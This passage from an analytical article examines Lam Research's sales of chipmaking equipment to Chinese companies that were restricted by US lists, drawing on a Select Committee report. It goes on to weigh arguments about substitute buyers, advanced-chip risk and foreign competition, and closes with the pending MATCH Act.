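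Lam then supplied data, and the Select Committee's October 2025 report says all five toolmakers cooperated. The data cover fiscal 2022 to 2024 and part of fiscal 2025. The committee assumed the companies' numbers were accurate and kept the underlying documents private, so outsiders can't check the numbers. It did not examine whether the companies had followed the law and alleges no violation. Each company told the committee that it complied with export rules or had adequate procedures for doing so.

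The committee calls a company a "restricted entity" if it, or a known affiliate, is on any of three US lists. The BIS Entity List governs exports, a Treasury list limits investment, and a Defense Department list names companies with ties to China's military. The committee counted Lam's sales to companies listed by February 2025 and, separately, its sales to companies already listed when Lam made the sale.

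| Lam's revenue from | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All customers in China | $4.5bn | $6.3bn |
| Companies restricted by February 2025 | $1.7bn (39%) | $3.7bn (59%) |
| – already restricted at the time of sale | $1.3bn (29%) | $0.4bn (7%) |
| – restricted only afterwards | $0.4bn (10%) | $3.3bn (52%) |
| Everyone else in China | $2.8bn | $2.6bn |

The totals come from Lam's quarterly figures, and the second row and the percentages in the third come from the committee. The other figures are calculated from these, assuming that no company left the lists before February 2025. Revenue from the companies restricted by that date rose by $2.0 billion, while Lam's total China revenue rose by $1.8 billion, so sales to all other customers in China, including foreign-owned plants, fell slightly.

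### Did Lam switch to substitute buyers?

The Select Committee suggests that Lam may have redirected sales from restricted companies to new ones that filled the same role. It notes that sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million while sales to the wider group rose by $2 billion.

These companies include SwaySure, Shenzhen Pengxinxu (PST) and SiEn, all among Lam's 30 largest customers in China. In October 2024, the committee's leaders had warned the Commerce Department that the three appeared to belong to a secret chipmaking network run by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design company. US officials barred exports to them that December, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025). An investment company owned by the Shenzhen government controls SwaySure, PST and a third chipmaker, PXW, which BIS had listed two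 years earlier. The owner could therefore keep buying through SwaySure and PST after PXW lost access.

But the $3.7 billion also includes any sales to CXMT, the DRAM maker. CXMT counts as restricted only because the Defense Department put it on its military list on 7 January 2025, more than six months after Lam's fiscal 2024 ended. That listing doesn't require exporters to get a licence. BIS still had not put CXMT on the Entity List when the committee reported, although the end-use control covered CXMT's advanced plants.

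The committee says that four of the five toolmakers sold to CXMT but doesn't name them. Lam is probably one of the four, since it reported heavy investment by Chinese DRAM makers that year and CXMT is the largest. The big customers that BIS had already listed were SMIC, which makes logic chips, and YMTC, which makes NAND. As a DRAM maker, CXMT can't replace either, so "substitute" is the wrong word if CXMT accounts for much of the increase.

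Lam's fiscal 2023 began three months before the first export rule, and about a third of the year's China revenue came from those three months. Some of the fall in sales to listed companies must therefore be due to the rule taking effect.

According to a footnote in the committee's report, some toolmakers said they shipped Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022 because customers outside China had cut spending in 2023. It is unclear from the footnote whether Lam was one of them. If it was, the leftover orders it shipped predated most of the listings, and it was not redirecting anything. But the deposits that newer Chinese customers paid Lam in early 2023 suggest that many of its orders were more recent. The report includes no reply from Lam to the substitution claim itself.

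Another footnote seems to swap the two ways of counting. It says that US toolmakers' sales to companies restricted by February 2025 fell, while sales to companies restricted at the time of sale held roughly steady. But the main text says that sales to companies restricted at the time of sale fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, and the Lam figures fit the main text.

Some Chinese owners probably shifted their buying to unlisted companies. The figures don't show that Lam steered them there, and without a breakdown of sales by customer, outsiders can't tell how much of the $2 billion came from this shift.

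### From mature lines to advanced chips

The argument against the sales is that a machine sold for a mature line could end up making advanced chips, because many of Lam's machines are node-agnostic. Koc and Hawkins (2024) reported in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* that SMIC used equipment from Lam and Applied Materials to make a 7 nm processor for a Huawei phone in 2023. Some of their sources said SMIC had obtained the machines before the October 2022 rule. The case therefore shows that Lam's equipment can be used to make advanced chips, but it provides little evidence of where the machines sold in 2023 and 2024 went.

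Etching and deposition matter more than usual to Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC because they can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. They instead print the finest patterns in several passes, with extra deposition and etching in between. ASML told the Select Committee that its older machines could reach 3 to 5 nm only with advanced deposition and etching equipment, and probably at an uneconomic yield.

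Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, is a better test because its move to advanced chips came after the sales boom. In March 2026, Reuters reported that the company was preparing a 7 nm process at Fab 6, a Shanghai plant that makes 28 and 22 nm chips. Development there had begun in 2025 with support from Huawei and Chinese toolmakers, including SiCarrier. Reuters could not determine which major equipment suppliers were involved.

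The following month the Commerce Department ordered several equipment companies by letter to halt certain shipments to Fab 6 and to another Hua Hong plant, 8a, believed to be under construction. Freifeld, also of Reuters, named Lam, Applied Materials and KLA as likely recipients. Such letters impose a licence requirement immediately, without the usual rule-writing, but only on the companies that receive them. One of Freifeld's sources said suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales.

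If that much business was at stake, American companies were probably equipping these plants or expecting to, though this doesn't prove that a Lam machine has processed a 7 nm wafer at Fab 6. The case exposes a weakness in the end-use control, which depends on the exporter knowing what a plant makes. Fab 6 was a mature plant until Hua Hong changed its plans for it, and Hua Hong had begun working on 7 nm the year before the letters went out.

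The strongest argument that the sales did not undercut the controls is that China's advanced output has stayed small. Hua Hong aimed to have the capacity to process only a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. TSMC processes about 1.3 million wafers a month across all its generations, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. The Select Committee cites a US government estimate that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. The highest estimate it cites, 800,000, relies on a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory. The committee expected US companies to produce and deploy more than 14 million, many of them two to four times as powerful.

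China might have made even fewer AI chips without the sales, so its small output doesn't show that they were harmless. Some of the analysts the committee cites think a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits that output more than anything else. That memory is stacked DRAM, and CXMT plans to make more of it. If Lam's sales did help China's AI industry, they probably did so more through DRAM than through the mature logic plants. The committee doesn't show that any of Lam's machines went to a high-bandwidth-memory line.

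### Linked buyers and machines already delivered

Critics also argue that requiring a licence for sales to one Chinese buyer achieves little, because the buyers are connected. CXMT has an unrestricted sister company in Beijing, CXJD, which buys from all five toolmakers. The Select Committee argues that such companies support each other's work and that plants can pass machines on, but it doesn't document a case involving a Lam machine. The suspended Affiliates Rule wouldn't fully solve the problem, because it may not cover a sister company under the same owner.

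BIS also approved many sales to restricted companies. One toolmaker, which the committee doesn't name, applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. Another toolmaker applied for 66, of which BIS approved 39 and denied 5. The committee thinks the approved machines were very likely not advanced.

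The objection about early buying is harder to answer, because a new listing doesn't remove equipment a company has already bought. By the time BIS barred SwaySure, PST and SiEn, Lam had sold more than $3 billion of equipment and services in a single fiscal year to companies that were not yet restricted.

Export controls cut restricted fabs off from American parts and service, which they need to keep their machines running well, but the loss takes time to hurt production. Koc and Hawkins report that Lam and Applied Materials began pulling staff out of China after the October 2022 rule, yet SMIC produced Huawei's chip in 2023. Dutch and Japanese engineers could keep servicing many of their own companies' machines.

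### Would China have bought the machines anyway?

Defenders of the sales say that foreign rivals would have taken the business. In 2024, according to the Select Committee, ASML sold $2.98 billion to companies that were already restricted and Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion. The three US toolmakers together sold $786 million, probably a bit over half of it by Lam. ASML's figure has little bearing on Lam, which doesn't make lithography machines. Tokyo Electron's figure is relevant because the company sells etch, deposition and cleaning machines, as Lam does, and usually doesn't need a US licence.

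Lam and KLA sold much less than ASML and Tokyo Electron to companies already under US restrictions, but the difference disappears if the count includes companies that Washington restricted later. On that basis, Lam and KLA together got 20% of their worldwide revenue from restricted companies in 2024, and ASML and Tokyo Electron got 19%.

Another defence of the sales is that Chinese revenue pays for research that keeps American toolmakers ahead. The committee answers with remarks from two chief executives in 2022. ASML's Peter Wennink said that if China were shut out, the fabs would be built somewhere else, and KLA's Rick Wallace said much the same about his customers' investment. This argument was unconvincing for Lam in late 2023, when its revenue outside China had halved and customers elsewhere were not stepping in to replace Chinese orders. It is far more convincing now that revenue outside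 China has nearly tripled.

Another worry is that bans push China to build its own machines. The committee's evidence for this comes from CSIS and another think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, and their share of the world market rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. These increases are consistent with controls giving Chinese fabs a reason to buy locally. But most of that period came before the October 2022 rule, and in 2015 China had already set targets for making its own equipment. Foreign companies still held 86% of the Chinese market in 2023.

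The committee disagrees. It thinks narrow controls are the ones that help Chinese toolmakers, who can concentrate on the few banned machines and learn by working with busy fabs that buy everything else abroad. A broad ban would force them to replace every kind of machine at once, with fewer fabs to learn from.

That argument may be right in the short run, because a fab missing one essential machine can't make chips, but it is less persuasive over a decade. A broad ban would also give Chinese toolmakers every customer that could no longer buy from Lam, and SiCarrier's part in Hua Hong's 7 nm work suggests they are already learning.

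### AI chips or older chips?

Much of the disagreement is about what the controls are for. BIS designed them to limit China's supply of advanced chips, especially for AI and the military. *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says the April 2026 letters had the same purpose. Judged by that aim, Lam's sales created a risk, mainly through DRAM makers and through mature-chip plants that might convert to making advanced chips, but there is no public evidence that the sales defeated the controls.

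The Select Committee also wants to stop the United States and its allies from becoming dependent on China for older chips, which go into cars, factories and weapons. China's share of that market has been growing. Lam's sales worked against this aim, since much of the capacity its Chinese customers were building was for older chips. But BIS had chosen not to pursue that aim, so the committee's complaint is about the rules themselves.

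The committee therefore wants a country-wide control on every machine that can process 300 mm wafers, the size modern fabs use, and wants BIS to list any Chinese logic chipmaker working at 45 nm or below. All three companies in the earlier example, including the unlisted one with a 28 nm plant, would then need a licence for their Lam etch machine and would probably be refused one. The committee concedes that such a ban could disrupt global chip supplies, and suggests letting companies keep servicing existing mature plants.

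### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would restrict some sales of chipmaking equipment to China. As Freifeld reported in *Micron pushes US Congress to crack down on chip tool sales*, the April 2026 draft targeted plants run by CXMT, YMTC and SMIC. It also restricted some machines throughout China, including ASML's immersion lithography machines. Foreign companies would need a licence to service equipment at the targeted plants, and the draft set out how the US would impose its controls on allies' companies if diplomacy failed.

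Micron, the American memory maker that competes with CXMT and YMTC, was one of the bill's main backers. Lam, Applied Materials, KLA and Tokyo Electron were also lobbying on it.

Most foreign opposition to the MATCH Act has come from China and the Netherlands. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk. In late November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said his government was focused on making sure the bill did not pass, according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026).

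The bill now looks more likely to pass. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Allies would have 150 days to bring their controls into line. Negotiators also softened the servicing terms, so that companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from doing so.

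The bill could both help and hurt Lam. Tokyo Electron would lose much of its freedom to sell where Lam can't, but Lam could also lose sales that it can now make without a licence, especially to any CXMT plants below the advanced threshold. How much Lam would lose depends on which etch and deposition machines the final text covers, and Congress had not released that text as of 4 December.
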